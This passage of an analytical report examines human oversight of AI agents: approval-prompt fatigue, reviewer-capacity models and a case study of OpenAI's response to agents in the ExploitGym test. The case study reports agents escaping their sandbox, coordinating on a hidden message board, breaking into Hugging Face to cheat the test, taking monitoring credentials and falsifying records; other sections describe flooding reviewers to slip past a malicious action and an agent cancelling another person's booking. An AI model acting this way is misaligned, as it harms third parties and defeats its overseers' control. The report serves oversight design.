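A firm can have limits that are not useful. FINRA's *Market Access Rule*, guidance from the self-regulatory body for US brokers, still lists firms that set thresholds at unreasonable levels or rely on several separate controls without considering their combined effect.

### Pauses for the whole market

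Unlike a broker's limit, which stops one firm, a market pause stops everyone from trading a particular stock. US exchanges introduced pauses for single stocks in June 2010, after a sudden crash that May. Mary Schapiro, who chaired the SEC, said in a statement reproduced by the law firm CMS (2012) that these pauses had halted some of the stocks affected by Knight and helped to limit the damage. They could not replace a limit on Knight, because they respond to a stock's price and not to one firm's growing position. In 79 of the 154 stocks, Knight's trades either made up no more than a fifth of the volume or did not contribute to a price move of over 5%.

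From April 2013, the exchanges gradually replaced these pauses with a more refined system called "limit up-limit down". The SEC had approved the system two months before Knight's failure, so it was not a response to that event. Moise and Flaherty (2017) explain how it works in *"Limit Up-Limit Down" Pilot Plan and Associated Events*. Software calculates a reference price for each share, generally based on its average price over the previous five minutes, and blocks trades that are more than a set percentage above or below it. If prices stay at the edge of this range for 15 seconds, the exchange pauses trading in the share for five minutes and restarts it with an auction. The 15-second wait lets trading continue when a price jumps only briefly.

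Moise and Flaherty found fewer trading pauses than before in large, heavily traded shares but more in the rest. Cancelled trades, their measure of clearly erroneous trades, did not fall overall.

Automatic pauses can also add to the disorder they are supposed to contain. On 24 August 2015, US shares opened sharply lower during a global sell-off, and automatic rules halted trading 1,278 times, according to InvestmentNews' *SEC report revisits sting of unsolved Aug. 24 market slide*. More than 80% of the halts involved exchange-traded products, mostly funds that hold other shares and trade on an exchange themselves. The NYSE's opening procedure, a safeguard that is partly manual on volatile days, had delayed trading in many of the companies these funds held, so traders lacked some of the prices they needed to value the funds. The delays contributed to the rapid falls in fund prices that set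 off the halts.

A separate safeguard, which should pause the whole market if the S&P 500 index falls by 7%, did not operate. An SEC staff note, summarised in Hedge Fund Alpha's *Equity Market Volatility*, found that the index fell by 5.2%, while the largest fund tracking it fell by 7.8%. Five minutes after the opening, only 38% of the NYSE-listed companies in the index had started trading. For the others, the index still used Friday's closing prices, which probably made the fall look smaller than it was.

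It is uncertain how much harm the halts did, because the market was already in trouble. Gerig and Murphy, in *The Determinants of ETF Trading Pauses on August 24th, 2015*, attribute the fund halts to a surge in trading and a shortage of people willing to take the other side. Exchanges nevertheless aligned their halt rules after inconsistent responses had made that day worse, according to Compliance Week's *Exchanges join forces to harmonize trading halts* (2016). Automatic pauses for AI agents could have similar side effects. If a rule pauses an agent that supplies data to fifty others, those fifty may start to fail and reach their own limits.

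### Harm that a threshold cannot measure

Trading is unusually well suited to numerical limits. Every order has a size and a price, so software can add up a firm's exposure before the next order goes out. A firm can also reverse much of the damage, at a cost, by selling shares it did not mean to buy.

The harms from an AI agent that writes code, sends emails and opens files can't be measured in a single unit. An oversight team can cap what it can count, such as money spent, files deleted or messages sent. These caps would stop an agent that deletes 10,000 files in a minute, the closest equivalent to Knight's failure, but not one that emails out a customer database, because a single email is within the limit. Setting the message cap to zero would prevent that email but make the agent useless for work that involves email.

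Limits can also miss harm that builds slowly. One exchange told the Chicago Fed that it could detect a runaway program that moved prices sharply, but not one that built up a position gradually. A group of agents could likewise divide a harmful task so that each stays below its own cap. A team would do better to require advance approval for rare, irreversible actions. For other actions, the stop-by-default rules that AI laboratories might adopt need triggers other than a running total. An unexplained attempt to reach a new machine could be a trigger, though someone would then have to judge which attempts were innocent.

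## Approval requests from AI agents and the people who answer them

When no numerical limit can separate harmful actions from useful ones, the usual safeguard is to ask a person. In an approval gate, an agent proposes an action, such as running a command, and a rule or a model rates its risk. The agent carries out low-risk actions immediately and waits for a person, often the employee who launched it, to approve or refuse the rest.

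The rule can rate a dangerous action as safe, in which case nobody sees the action until it has happened. It can also rate a harmless action as risky, so that somebody has to answer an unnecessary question. One such question takes a few seconds, but hundreds of them can use up the attention that the gate depends on.

### Saturation without a backlog

The overload of Waymo's remote staff in San Francisco was visible to anyone stuck behind a stationary car, but an approval gate can hide overload because reviewers decide how long to spend on each request. Suppose that reading a request properly takes two minutes, so an engineer who does nothing else can handle 30 an hour. If 120 arrive in an hour, the engineer can leave 90 of them waiting or spend 30 seconds on each. Spending 30 seconds on each keeps the agents working and the queue empty.

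In the queue formula for the robotaxis, a worker's speed was fixed. A reviewer who always keeps up works faster as more requests arrive, so when requests double, the time spent reading each one halves and the delay doesn't grow. A manager who measured capacity by output would conclude that this engineer can handle 120 requests an hour.

As with the wrongly discharged patients in the emergency department simulation, the harm from approving requests unread appears later, and the oversight team gets no warning of it from the queue. *Risks and controls for multi-agent systems* (Reid, O'Callaghan and colleagues, 2026), a report for the Australian government, lists oversight that "saturates faster than humans can intervene" among the ways multi-agent systems can fail.

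### How often people say yes

Most public data on approvals come from Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent. By default, it used to request approval before running a command or modifying a file. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* acknowledges that this led to "approval fatigue", in which people stop paying close attention to what they approve. Users could avoid these requests by confining the agent to a sandbox, an isolated environment where it can do little damage, or by turning off all permission prompts.

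Resilient Cyber's *The human in the loop illusion* quotes an Anthropic figure that users approved 93% of permission prompts. By August 2026 the figure had risen to 97%, according to Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code*, which announced that an automatic check would replace most prompts on several subscription plans. The Decoder's *AI agents are thriving in software development but barely exist anywhere else* reports that new users let the agent run without any approvals in about 20% of sessions, and that users allow it more autonomy as they gain experience.

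Even careful reviewers can have a high approval rate. If one request in a hundred is harmful, a perfect reviewer approves the other 99. Hyrax, a software vendor, points out that the same users reject 39% of the plans that Claude Code proposes before it starts work, and infers that they read plans carefully but approve prompts by reflex. That is plausible, but people may also reject a plan because it would build the wrong thing, and such rejections are weak evidence of whether they would spot a dangerous step.

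Better evidence comes from a trial in which Anthropic knew which commands were dangerous. People blocked 143 of the 1,053 dangerous commands (13.6%), while the automatic check blocked 937 (89%). The check blocked 800 commands that people had approved and would have allowed six that people blocked. Unless' *Approval is not oversight* (2026) gives 1,053 as the number of paid testers, whereas Hyrax gives it as the number of commands. Both would be right if each tester met one dangerous command.

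Anthropic published the human figure to support replacing the prompts, so a low figure helped its case. This weakens Unless's argument that the figure is especially credible because Anthropic had no commercial reason to make it look bad. Paid testers may also be less careful than engineers who have to repair the damage. Still, these objections don't easily explain a gap as large as that between 13.6% and 89%.

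### Thirty-six people and a coding agent

In *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents*, a November 2026 study of failed agent runs, Wang, Wen and colleagues cite two results to show that oversight depends on reviewers' workload and the evidence they have. One is an experiment on people who checked a coding agent's work, and the other is a calculation of how much review different agents need. The original papers attach qualifications to both results.

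In an experiment reported in *Looks Fine to Me*, Dissanayake, Weerasinghe and colleagues (2026) gave 36 people six short programming tasks each. For every task, a coding agent wrote a function and the participant decided when it was ready to hand over. The agent's code was correct in two tasks. In two others, it failed an automatic check, and a comment explained the problem. In the other two, it had a "silent" defect that passed the check. The instructions warned participants that the check covered only basic functionality.

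Participants fixed 28 of the 71 silent defects with a usable result, or 39%. In 34 of the 43 cases where they failed, they rated their confidence in the solution at four or five out of five. They had only six tasks and no stream of permission requests to answer, so the experiment shows how scrutiny can fail even when people are not overloaded.

Wang and colleagues attribute the misses to generic checks that could not reveal the defect. That describes most of them, but the original paper allows a finer breakdown of the 43 failures:

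- In 6, participants relied on the automatic check alone.
- In 23, they made only general checks, such as rerunning the supplied example or asking the agent to check its own code.
- In 5, they tested a specific requirement, but not the one that the agent had violated.
- In 5, they produced output that revealed the defect but did not recognise it.
- In 4, they recognised the defect but did not manage to fix it.

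One task shows the difference between a general check and a useful one. The agent had to add up a customer's charges, and its code ignored refunds instead of subtracting them. Rerunning the supplied example or testing a cancelled charge might not expose this error. A test with one charge and an equal refund would, because the total should be zero.

When participants tested specific requirements, they fixed 26 of 40 defects, compared with 2 of 31 otherwise. The comparison probably exaggerates what better testing alone would achieve, because stronger programmers are more likely to think of the right test. The overall rate also depended heavily on the task, as participants fixed one defect 75% of the time and another only 8%.

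### Four ways in which scrutiny fails

**Automation bias** is the tendency to accept a machine's suggestion even when it is wrong. In five of the cases above, participants handed over the code despite having evidence of the defect on their screens. *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi, 2026) reviews research on this tendency and finds similar shortcuts among experienced developers. Some assume that an agent will do what its plan describes, or that code is correct if it passes its tests. These examples come from *Human oversight of agentic systems in practice* (Dhanorkar, Passi and Vorvoreanu, 2026), an exploratory study that found developers supervise agents with improvised and changing practices.

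**Fatigue** is a decline in scrutiny as the number of decisions grows. In Anthropic's trial, testers blocked about 17% of dangerous commands early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more prompts. However, fatigue explains only a small part of their failure to block dangerous commands. If they had kept up the early rate, they would have blocked about 179 of the 1,053 commands, 36 more than they did.

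Dissanayake and colleagues saw the opposite trend. Participants fixed 10 of 36 silent defects in the first half of the session and 18 of 35 in the second. Between the halves, they saw the results of their first three solutions, and several said that an unexpected failure had made them check more carefully. Feedback may offset fatigue, at least over a few tasks.

**Disengagement** means the reviewer stops following the work, even if fully rested. In preliminary interviews with 12 regular AI users, one described scrolling through YouTube while a coding agent worked. Surprise can bring attention back, but perhaps not for long. Participants fixed 12 of 24 silent defects that came immediately after a visible failure, but only 1 of 11 when one correct task came in between. The 1-of-11 result comes from only six people, so the effect may be much weaker than it looks.

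**Loss of skill** happens more slowly. In 1983 the psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge described an "irony of automation" in which the more a system does by itself, the less practice its operators get for when they must step in. Mitchell and colleagues cite studies that link prolonged use of AI to weaker critical thinking and poorer vigilance, but regard some of this evidence as preliminary.

The experiment with 36 people shows that skill matters for oversight. Beginners fixed 17% of the silent defects, intermediate programmers 39% and advanced programmers 57%. People who often used AI agents did no worse than others. One interviewee felt their coding skills were "getting rusty", but a single session cannot show whether using agents erodes reviewers' skills over months.

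These problems need different remedies. A break may help a tired reviewer, but it won't help one who cannot read the code.

### Five requests a day or five hundred

*Oversight Has a Capacity* (Turan, 2026) compares two guards (software that decides which of a coding agent's actions a person must review). One guard escalates five actions a day and the other five hundred. Turan argues that the first is safer, though most people would expect the opposite, because a reviewer who gets five requests will read each one, while a reviewer who gets five hundred will be accepting malicious actions out of habit by the three-hundredth routine approval.

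The rest of the paper models this effect. A reviewer judges the first *C* requests perfectly, and then becomes less reliable with every further request. The probability that the reviewer correctly stops a dangerous action at position *n* in the day's sequence is

r(n) = max(0.2, 1 − 0.02 × max(0, n − C))

If *C* is 25, the reviewer has a 60% chance of catching a dangerous action at the 45th request and a 20% chance from the 65th onwards.

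Turan applied the model to 125 actions that a coding agent might propose, many of them chosen to be hard to judge, and labelled 42 as safe, 52 as needing approval and 31 as actions to block. A language model gave the less obvious actions a risk score from 0 to 100, and varying the score needed for escalation changed how many actions reached the reviewer. Escalating almost everything worked best for a reviewer who never tires, when a missed action of the worst kind counted as fifty times as bad as a false alarm. With a reviewer who tires, escalating everything let more dangerous actions through than escalating about two-thirds.

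| Requests before the reviewer tires | Safest share of actions to escalate | Dangerous actions that get through at that share | Dangerous actions that get through if the reviewer sees everything |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 64% | 56% | 69% |
| 25 | 64% | 42% | 57% |
| 50 | 72% | 22% | 39% |

A harmless request does damage in this model because it pushes every later request back one place. Suppose *C* is 25 and the reviewer already faces 100 requests. Adding a harmless one at the start of the day moves 40 of them one place further into the range where reliability falls by two percentage points per request. If those 40 were all dangerous, the reviewer would catch 0.8 fewer of them on average.

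But the guard that escalates only five requests is safer only if those five include the dangerous action more than about 27% of the time. By the same formula, a reviewer with a capacity of 25 who receives 500 requests catches a dangerous action at a random position about 27% of the time. A reviewer who receives five requests catches it every time, if the guard escalates it. The 27% threshold is a serious condition, because Turan's own guard could avoid missing dangerous actions only by stopping almost every safe one.

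An attacker could also tire the reviewer deliberately by surrounding one malicious action with routine ones. In the simulation, with a capacity of 25, a guard that escalated 88% of routine actions let the malicious one through 40% of the time after 50 routine actions. With a guard that escalated 26%, the attack never succeeded until there were about 100 routine actions. This attack combines numerous and adversarial load, and the selective guard only increases the number of routine actions the attacker needs.

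All these results come from modelling, not from trials with people. Turan assumed the shape of the fatigue curve, took the mechanism from earlier research, and says a study with people is needed. The three "reviewers" who disagreed about which actions were risky were personas played by a language model. Their agreement was 0.52 on a scale where 0 means chance agreement and 1 means perfect agreement.

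Anthropic's trial supports the direction of the curve but not its starting point, because testers missed about 83% of dangerous commands early in a session. The model also doesn't include breaks for the reviewer to recover. The recommendation to escalate 64% to 72% of actions should not carry over to ordinary work, because 83 of Turan's 125 actions (66%) were dangerous. If nearly all of an agent's actions are harmless, the safest share to escalate is probably much lower.

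### Equal accuracy, unequal amounts of review

The second result Wang and colleagues cite shows that the number of requests also depends on how well an agent signals its own mistakes. *READY or Not* (Chatrath, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) tested 16 AI systems on 750 questions about patient records, such as whether someone developed a kidney injury within 48 hours of a scan. Each system answered and stated its confidence. Answers below a chosen confidence level would go to a clinician, and the rest would stand without review.

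Without clinician review, GPT-5.4 was right 72.8% of the time and Claude Sonnet 5 72.5%. Reaching a reliability target of 76% with statistical confidence required a clinician to review 39.2% of GPT-5.4's answers but only 29.6% of Sonnet 5's. Sonnet 5's stated confidence predicted its errors better than GPT-5.4's did. In the half of cases where each system was most confident, Sonnet 5 was right 83.7% of the time and GPT-5.4 79.2%.

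At a hospital with 1,000 cases a day and ten minutes per review, clinicians would spend about 65 hours a day reviewing cases from GPT-5.4 and about 49 reviewing cases from Sonnet 5. The gap depends on the chosen target because some systems state only a few distinct levels of confidence. Gemini 3.1 Pro used just five, and under this method it could meet the target only by sending every case to a person.

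Wang and colleagues quote the two percentages without the assumption behind them. Chatrath and colleagues had no clinicians review cases in their study. They assumed that 90% of reviewed cases would end with the right answer, however many cases there were. If an agent was right in half of the cases sent for review, clinicians would have to correct four out of five of its errors, and not change any right answers to wrong ones, to reach 90%. In Dissanayake and colleagues' experiment, which involved a different kind of work, programmers corrected about two out of five silent defects.

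Sonnet 5's arrangement would still meet the target if only 68% of reviewed cases ended correctly, while GPT-5.4's needs at least 80.5%. If reviewers become less accurate as their load grows, as in Turan's model, GPT-5.4's arrangement is at a disadvantage because it both sends them more work and depends more on their accuracy.

### Fewer questions, or none

Resilient Cyber argues that human approval is no longer a meaningful safety control. For routine single commands, the evidence largely supports this. In Anthropic's trial, the automatic check alone missed 116 dangerous commands, and human approval would have stopped six of them. Frequent approval requests also become unmanageable as the number of agents grows. Wang and colleagues cite a survey of 86 deployed systems in which 68% ran for at most ten steps before a person intervened. If twenty agents each took 1,000 steps a day and asked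 for approval every ten steps, they would produce 2,000 requests a day, or about 67 hours of work at two minutes each.

The company Unless, which sells AI agents, objects that human reviewers and automatic checks both judge a single step without the context that makes it dangerous. It still wants people to decide which systems an agent can reach and which of its actions are irreversible, but to do so in advance and have software enforce those limits.

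*Unless* describes an Australian who asked an agent to book a gym class. The agent found that the booking system did not check who was cancelling a reservation, so it removed the person at the top of the waiting list and moved its user up. According to *Unless*, a permission prompt would have done nothing, because the user had asked for a booking and got one. But a prompt might have helped if it had asked the user to approve cancelling another member's place, rather than just booking the class.

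Limits set in advance have drawbacks too. Anthropic describes sandboxes as safe but a lot of work to maintain, since someone has to configure each new capability. The people who set the limits may also fail to foresee a harmful action, as the gym did. According to Unless, Anthropic still recommends that a person review high-stakes changes to production infrastructure, the systems that customers depend on.

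The case for keeping human approval is therefore stronger if agents ask much less often and reviewers get more help with each decision. If the engineer with 120 requests an hour got only 20, they could spend three minutes on each, more than the two that a proper reading takes. The remaining requests should concern plans and irreversible actions. The help could include a list of requirements that the automatic tests have not covered, as Dissanayake and colleagues suggest, or evidence that the agent has overlooked. Wang and colleagues had an AI model analyse 95 failed runs. It found that 72% contained evidence against the error before the run failed, and that in most of those no agent acted on the evidence.

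Grunde-McLaughlin, Mozannar and colleagues (2026) write in *Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight* that it is a critical challenge to record an agent's steps in enough detail to inform people without overwhelming them. Mitchell and colleagues also want employers to rotate reviewers and preserve their skills. Neither Mitchell and colleagues nor Dissanayake and colleagues tested such designs against frequent prompts, so the evidence for them is still indirect.

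Legal requirements may not solve this problem. The EU's AI Act requires effective human oversight of high-risk systems, including awareness of automation bias, but *Regulating AI Agents* (Gardhouse, Oueslati and Kolt, 2026) finds the Act's approach poorly suited to systems meant to work largely without people. Lawmakers have also postponed the obligations for high-risk systems to December 2027 or August 2028, depending on the type of system.

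An oversight team can test its reviewers without waiting for regulators. It could mix fake requests that look dangerous but are harmless into the normal stream and count how many the reviewers refuse. If they refuse only 3 of 20, their true refusal rate for such requests is very unlikely to be above 40%. Comparing refusal rates at the start and end of a shift would show whether fatigue is part of the problem. Telling reviewers which fake requests they missed would give them the feedback that seemed to help in the experiment.

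## OpenAI's response to the Hugging Face intrusion of July 2026

In the summer of 2026, OpenAI's responders received only a few alerts about the agents that later attacked another company. They investigated those alerts and found serious trouble, but the tests that caused it continued. Their problem was different from that of a reviewer who gets hundreds of approval requests a day and may let a dangerous one through unread.

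The agents were taking ExploitGym, a test of how well AI models can exploit flaws in software. Some of them got out of their isolated test environment, exchanged messages without permission and broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. The main aim of the break-in was to learn how to cheat on the test. *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026) estimates that about 1,200 agents communicated on an improvised message board and that about 700 of them joined the attack. Wijk and Cotra work at METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, and Greenblatt is chief scientist at Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation.

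### The warnings and what staff did about them

Most public information about the response comes from a technical report that OpenAI published on 26 August. The table compares the report's dates with 11 July, when the intrusion into Hugging Face's systems began.

| Date | What staff learned | What they did | Distance from 11 July |
|---|---|---|---|
| Late May | A team saw an agent using a message board and some forbidden internet access | Not public | About 46 days before |
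| 27 June | A security tool detected network scanning, which responders traced to ExploitGym | Advised that stopping the test was not required | 14 days before |
| 5 July | After an outage late on 4 July, responders found that someone had taken over a shared server | Took the server offline and rebuilt it | 6 days before |
| 7 July | Nothing new that OpenAI has disclosed | Resumed the tests | 4 days before |
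| 16 July | Hugging Face announced that it had suffered an intrusion | Contacted Hugging Face the next day, as a customer | 5 days after |
| 19 July | A security tool detected unusual account activity | Began stopping the tests | 8 days after |
| 20 July | Evidence linked the agents to Hugging Face | Told Hugging Face and blocked the test completely | 9 days after |

OpenAI says only that one internal team had noticed some instances of its models exploiting a flaw to reach the internet, and it has not explained what the team did about it. The Next Web's *OpenAI says earlier signals could have prevented the Hugging Face breach* goes further than the evidence when it says that OpenAI "knew in late May" that this was happening.

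Responders opened a security incident at 19:50 UTC on 5 July and had a rebuilt server running less than five and a half hours later. They revoked the agents' credentials and reported the flaw to the software's developer the next day. But agents were on the internet again within about a day of the tests resuming.

The alert came at 12:03 UTC on 19 July, and responders began to stop the tests at 17:37, five hours and 34 minutes later. The introduction to OpenAI's report dates the first containment measures to 20 July. The dates probably differ because responders started by ending individual runs and blocked the whole test the following day.

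About 205 hours passed between the first confirmed leak from Hugging Face's systems, at 04:38 UTC on 11 July, and the moment responders began stopping the tests. Less than 3% of that time came after the alert. A faster reaction on 19 July would not have helped Hugging Face, because the intrusion there had ended six days earlier. According to OpenAI, less than 13 hours passed between the first command on a Hugging Face machine and administrator-level access across several groups of machines. An alert at the start of that period could have helped a great deal, because responders working at their 19 July pace would have begun stopping the tests before half of it had passed.

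The five and a half hours did matter for OpenAI's own systems, because the agents were still extending their access. The secrets they obtained included credentials for the monitoring tool that had raised the alert. OpenAI does not report that any agent used these credentials to interfere with monitoring, but responders in that position have to check whether they can still trust their monitoring tools.

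Shutting the models down everywhere took much longer. OpenAI reported on 23 July that it had shut down all work involving the family of research models behind most of the attack. It ended training and use of the main model on 25 July. It then found another version from the same family and shut it down on 29 July, ten days after the alert.

### Was there too much work?

The agents sent more than 70,000 messages and files in just over five days. A person who spent ten seconds on each would have needed about 194 hours, so the volume could have overloaded human reviewers.

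But nobody at OpenAI had the job of reading them. The company used chain-of-thought monitoring, software that checks models' written reasoning for signs of misbehaviour, on many training runs and most internal coding agents. The monitoring did not run on these tests, according to OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), so it added no alerts to the responders' queue.

OpenAI has described only three occasions when alerts led staff to investigate the agents' activity, on 27 June, 5 July and 19 July, and staff acted each time. On 27 June they traced the scanning to the right test and, by OpenAI's account, connected it with the message board. If the problem had been a simple backlog, staff would not have examined that alert.

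An older figure also suggests a modest load. In *OpenAI Deploys GPT-5.4 to Monitor AI Agents for Misalignment Risks*, Ellis (2026) reports that monitoring of OpenAI's coding agents had produced about 1,000 moderate alerts for human review in five months, or six to seven a day. None had reached the highest level, and many came from OpenAI's own deliberate tests. But the count ends in March and leaves out alerts from security tools, so it is weak evidence of how busy the responders were in June.

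Overload may have played a less visible part. Responders can keep up by spending less time on each investigation, just as reviewers can with approval requests. The three alerts also all came on weekends: Saturday 27 June, Sunday 5 July, which was the day after a national holiday, and Sunday 19 July, at about 5 am in San Francisco, where OpenAI has its headquarters. OpenAI could have been short of responders at those times even if it had plenty overall.

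### Knowledge that did not reach the people in charge

There is more direct evidence that knowledge was divided. OpenAI concedes that the leaders responsible for the 5 July response were not aware of the message board or of the significance of agents communicating. Yet one team had seen an agent using a board in late May, and responders had come across one again on 27 June.

This information would have changed how the leaders understood the damage on 5 July. It would have shown them that agents had been sharing discoveries and reaching the internet for more than five weeks. Without it, they saw only a server with a security flaw, so they closed the flaw, removed the exposed credentials and rebuilt the server. That is a reasonable response to an ordinary intruder, but closing one route does not solve the larger problem if the next round of tests brings in similar agents that can look for another.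 Rebuilding the server also happened to clear the message board, the most obvious sign of that problem.

OpenAI could have changed the test as part of a response aimed at the agents. ExploitGym has 898 tasks, of which 198 had never been solved by an OpenAI model and some may be impossible. These 198 tasks made up 22% of the test but 93% of the tasks that agents discussed on the message board during the intrusion. Removing them before 7 July would have taken away much of the reason to cheat, though OpenAI may have understood this only afterwards.

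Incident responders handled both the 27 June alert and the 5 July compromise, so knowledge must have been lost within the response organisation as well as between departments, perhaps between on-call staff and their leaders or from one shift to the next. A searchable record of past cases might fix this, whereas requiring more teams to join a response would not. With such a record, a responder who looked up the damaged server on 5 July would have found the investigation from eight days earlier.

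Each company also had only part of the information. Hugging Face had gone to the police before it knew who was responsible (Booth, 2026, *How OpenAI Lost Control of an AI Model*). OpenAI first contacted Hugging Face on 17 July to ask whether the intrusion had affected OpenAI's data (Fortune, 2026, *OpenAI publishes technical report on how its agents hacked Hugging Face*). Three days later, OpenAI's responders found Hugging Face credentials among files the agents had stored elsewhere. OpenAI asked Hugging Face to revoke the credentials and learned that it had already done so, because both companies were investigating the same attack (Willison, 2026, *Now we have a timeline of the OpenAI accidental attack*).

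Hugging Face had also come across the name of an OpenAI server during its investigation, but public accounts do not give the date. If it already had the name on 17 July, the two companies could have made the connection in their first conversation by comparing technical evidence. That would have been too late to protect Hugging Face, but OpenAI could have stopped the tests two days earlier, before the agents gained administrator access to one of its own research clusters.

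### Who could stop the tests?

OpenAI writes that on 27 June its on-call staff "advised" that stopping the test was not required. That wording suggests that someone else made the final decision, but OpenAI does not say who received the advice or whether anyone had asked for a stop. The Next Web reports that the on-call staff made the decision themselves. If so, they had the authority to stop the test but chose not to.

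The main evidence that authority was unclear is indirect. OpenAI's reforms include clearer rules on who can stop a run and who can approve restarting it, which suggests that not everyone understood the earlier rules. But responders took a shared server offline on the day they found the compromise and stopped tests within hours on 19 July, so somebody evidently had enough authority to act in an obvious emergency. Doubt about who decides would have mattered more on 27 June, when stopping meant interrupting research over something that might have been harmless.

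Staff may also have misjudged what they saw. The agents' task in ExploitGym is to attack software, so a responder might expect signs of an attack during the test, just as refinery operators expect low-flow alarms from a unit they have shut down. But it was abnormal for the agents to scan OpenAI's network and communicate through a shared server. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Offers Straight-Laced Postmortem Of The HuggingFace Hack*, complains that OpenAI's report contains essentially none of its employees' reasoning. Without that, outsiders cannot tell whether the advice was a careful judgement, a hurried one or a guess about what managers wanted.

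The decision to resume on 7 July came two days after responders discovered that someone had administrator control of a server that many tests shared. OpenAI has not said who judged the repairs sufficient or what evidence they had.

The public record best supports divided knowledge as the explanation for the delay. Unclear authority is plausible, but the case for it depends heavily on later reforms. A simple backlog fits the record least well. OpenAI wrote in its technical report that some early signals "could have" led to an earlier response, wording that Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) quotes, but in its summary from the same day it wrote that they "should have".

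### Records that would settle the question

For each alert, the most useful records would cover:

- how many responders were on duty and how many other cases they had open
- when a person first looked at the alert and how long they spent on it
- who read the conclusions, and when
- who asked for a stop or a restart, and how long the answer took

These records would distinguish between the three explanations. Suppose responders usually spent three hours on an alert like the one on 27 June, but spent 20 minutes on that one because nine other cases were open. Overload would be a credible cause even though nobody missed the alert. If instead the day was quiet and they wrote a full account that no leader opened before 7 July, the problem was communication.

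The delay on 19 July could be broken down in the same way. If nobody opened the alert until 16:30, OpenAI needed better paging or more weekend staff. If someone understood it by 13:00 but got permission to act only at 17:30, the problem was a lack of authority to act. If the responders needed the whole time to work out which test was responsible, a better record of what was running would have helped more than extra people. OpenAI says it is still reviewing the practices that shaped its detection and response, so it may already have some of these answers.

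### The outside investigation left out the responders

Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt did not examine OpenAI's response. The seven questions they settled on with the company covered the models, their instructions, what the agents did and why, whether they hid their actions, how they cooperated, and whether the test contributed. The scope excluded the effectiveness of OpenAI's safeguards, its investigation process and its planned remedies. The agreed period, 26 June to 13 July, includes the advice of 27 June, the repair of 5 July and the restart of 7 July, but none of the questions concerned the people who made those decisions.

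Jackson and Ford (2026), in *The report into OpenAI's escaping models reveals a deeper problem*, credit OpenAI with inviting outsiders but call the limits of the investigation "terrifying". Three researchers had six days to investigate. They could not use the unreleased model that powered about 95% of the agents, and OpenAI limited the dates they could examine. Jackson and Ford accept that such limits could be legitimate, but they object mainly that a company whose models had escaped got to choose the investigators and what they saw.

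The complaint about data is weaker than the one about scope. OpenAI invited the researchers back twice and gave them more data, which they estimate eventually covered a little over 90% of the agents' activity on the main message board from 7 to 13 July. OpenAI told them that its own researchers could not use the model either.

Even so, the three researchers had far too much to read. They had about 1,300 transcripts, or about 72 per researcher per day. Most were very long, often many millions of tokens (the word fragments that models process). The researchers therefore relied heavily on GPT-5.6 Sol, an OpenAI model that had taken part in the attack. They caught it making errors and could not rule out that it had misled them. About 7% of the transcripts also contained records that agents had falsified, though the researchers found only small-scale examples.

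OpenAI provided free use of its models but did not otherwise pay for the investigation. It could remove any non-public information from the published version. Wijk and colleagues say that OpenAI removed nothing important to their conclusions, except where they noted it. In a footnote, they acknowledge that they were conscious of the risk of discouraging companies from inviting outsiders in future, and that this affected some judgement calls during drafting and editing, but they stand by their findings. This pressure would probably be stronger in an investigation of managers' decisions, since a company has more to lose from criticism of its staff than from a description of what its agents did.

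Finding out why staff let the tests continue would have required interviews with the responders and access to their case notes, not more time with the transcripts. The researchers also did not see OpenAI's report before publication or check its claims. OpenAI says that external advisers, including the security company CrowdStrike, helped validate its key findings, but those advisers were working for OpenAI.

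### Pause unless the alert is false

On 18 August 2026, OpenAI set out new response rules in *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities*. Inexpensive detectors now check everything a model produces and pass suspicious cases to more powerful automated investigators. OpenAI aims to issue an alert within 30 minutes after this system surfaces concerning activity, so the target does not cover any delay between the agent's action and its detection.

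The most severe alerts, such as a likely breach of a critical security boundary, page the safety, security and research teams at any hour. Those teams then have 30 minutes to prove that the alert is false. If they can't, OpenAI expects them to pause the activity. If everyone meets the time limits, a pause comes within an hour of detection. On 19 July, responders began stopping the tests more than five and a half hours after the alert.

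On 27 June the test continued because staff did not think a stop was necessary. Under the new rule, staff should stop a test that has an alert of the highest severity unless they can show that the alert is wrong. This is nearly a stop by default, but a person still has to carry it out. In August OpenAI was working on a way to end tests automatically if nobody answered a page, and its long-term aim is fully automatic shutdown for severe problems. Automation would matter most for fast failures, since at its average rate of loss Knight Capital would have lost about $306 million in half an hour.

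The rule works only if a "false" alert means that the activity did not happen or that somebody had authorised it. A plausible explanation for the activity should not be enough. The 27 June alert was accurate, because agents were scanning the network, but a responder who believed that this was normal for a hacking test might have labelled it a false positive and let the test continue.

Severity triggers could close this loophole. They specify in advance which behaviour staff must escalate and what response it requires. OpenAI's examples include attempts to get around a boundary, unauthorised coordination between agents, and bypassing another company's security controls. On 27 June, responders had apparently seen evidence of the first two, so a trigger could have required them to escalate however they judged the risk. OpenAI was still developing these triggers when it published its report.

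The company also promised to clarify who has the authority to pause or end an activity, isolate systems, notify outsiders and approve a restart. The authority to approve a restart would cover a decision like that of 7 July, but OpenAI's August publications do not say who will hold it. The authority to stop is clearer, at least for the most severe alerts, because the responders who are paged can end the experiments concerned, even at 5 am on a Sunday.

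Staff also need a quick way to act on a decision. OpenAI's *Control Room* describes a central system, built since the incident, that tracks every research workload in which a model produces output. The system can halt that output within 35 seconds of a decision to intervene, and it stops the models if it fails. A complete list of workloads should make it much harder to overlook a model for ten days, as happened in July. By November OpenAI was monitoring all internal uses of its models that involved tools, according to EconoTimes' *OpenAI tightens model safeguards after security incident* (2026).

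OpenAI estimates that monitoring adds roughly 20% to the computing cost of running the monitored models. False alerts also interrupt research. If three responders each need 20 minutes to disprove an alert and ten false alerts arrive together, the responders can clear only three within the half hour, and the other seven experiments pause unnecessarily. When responders are overloaded, pausing experiments is still much safer than letting them continue unchecked.

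If harmless pauses become common, however, researchers will want their experiments resumed, and responders will be tempted to dismiss alerts after a quick look. The overload would then be as hard to see as it is with approval requests. OpenAI could detect this by having a second person re-examine a random sample of dismissed alerts and count how many were real.

### Would the new monitoring have prevented the attack?

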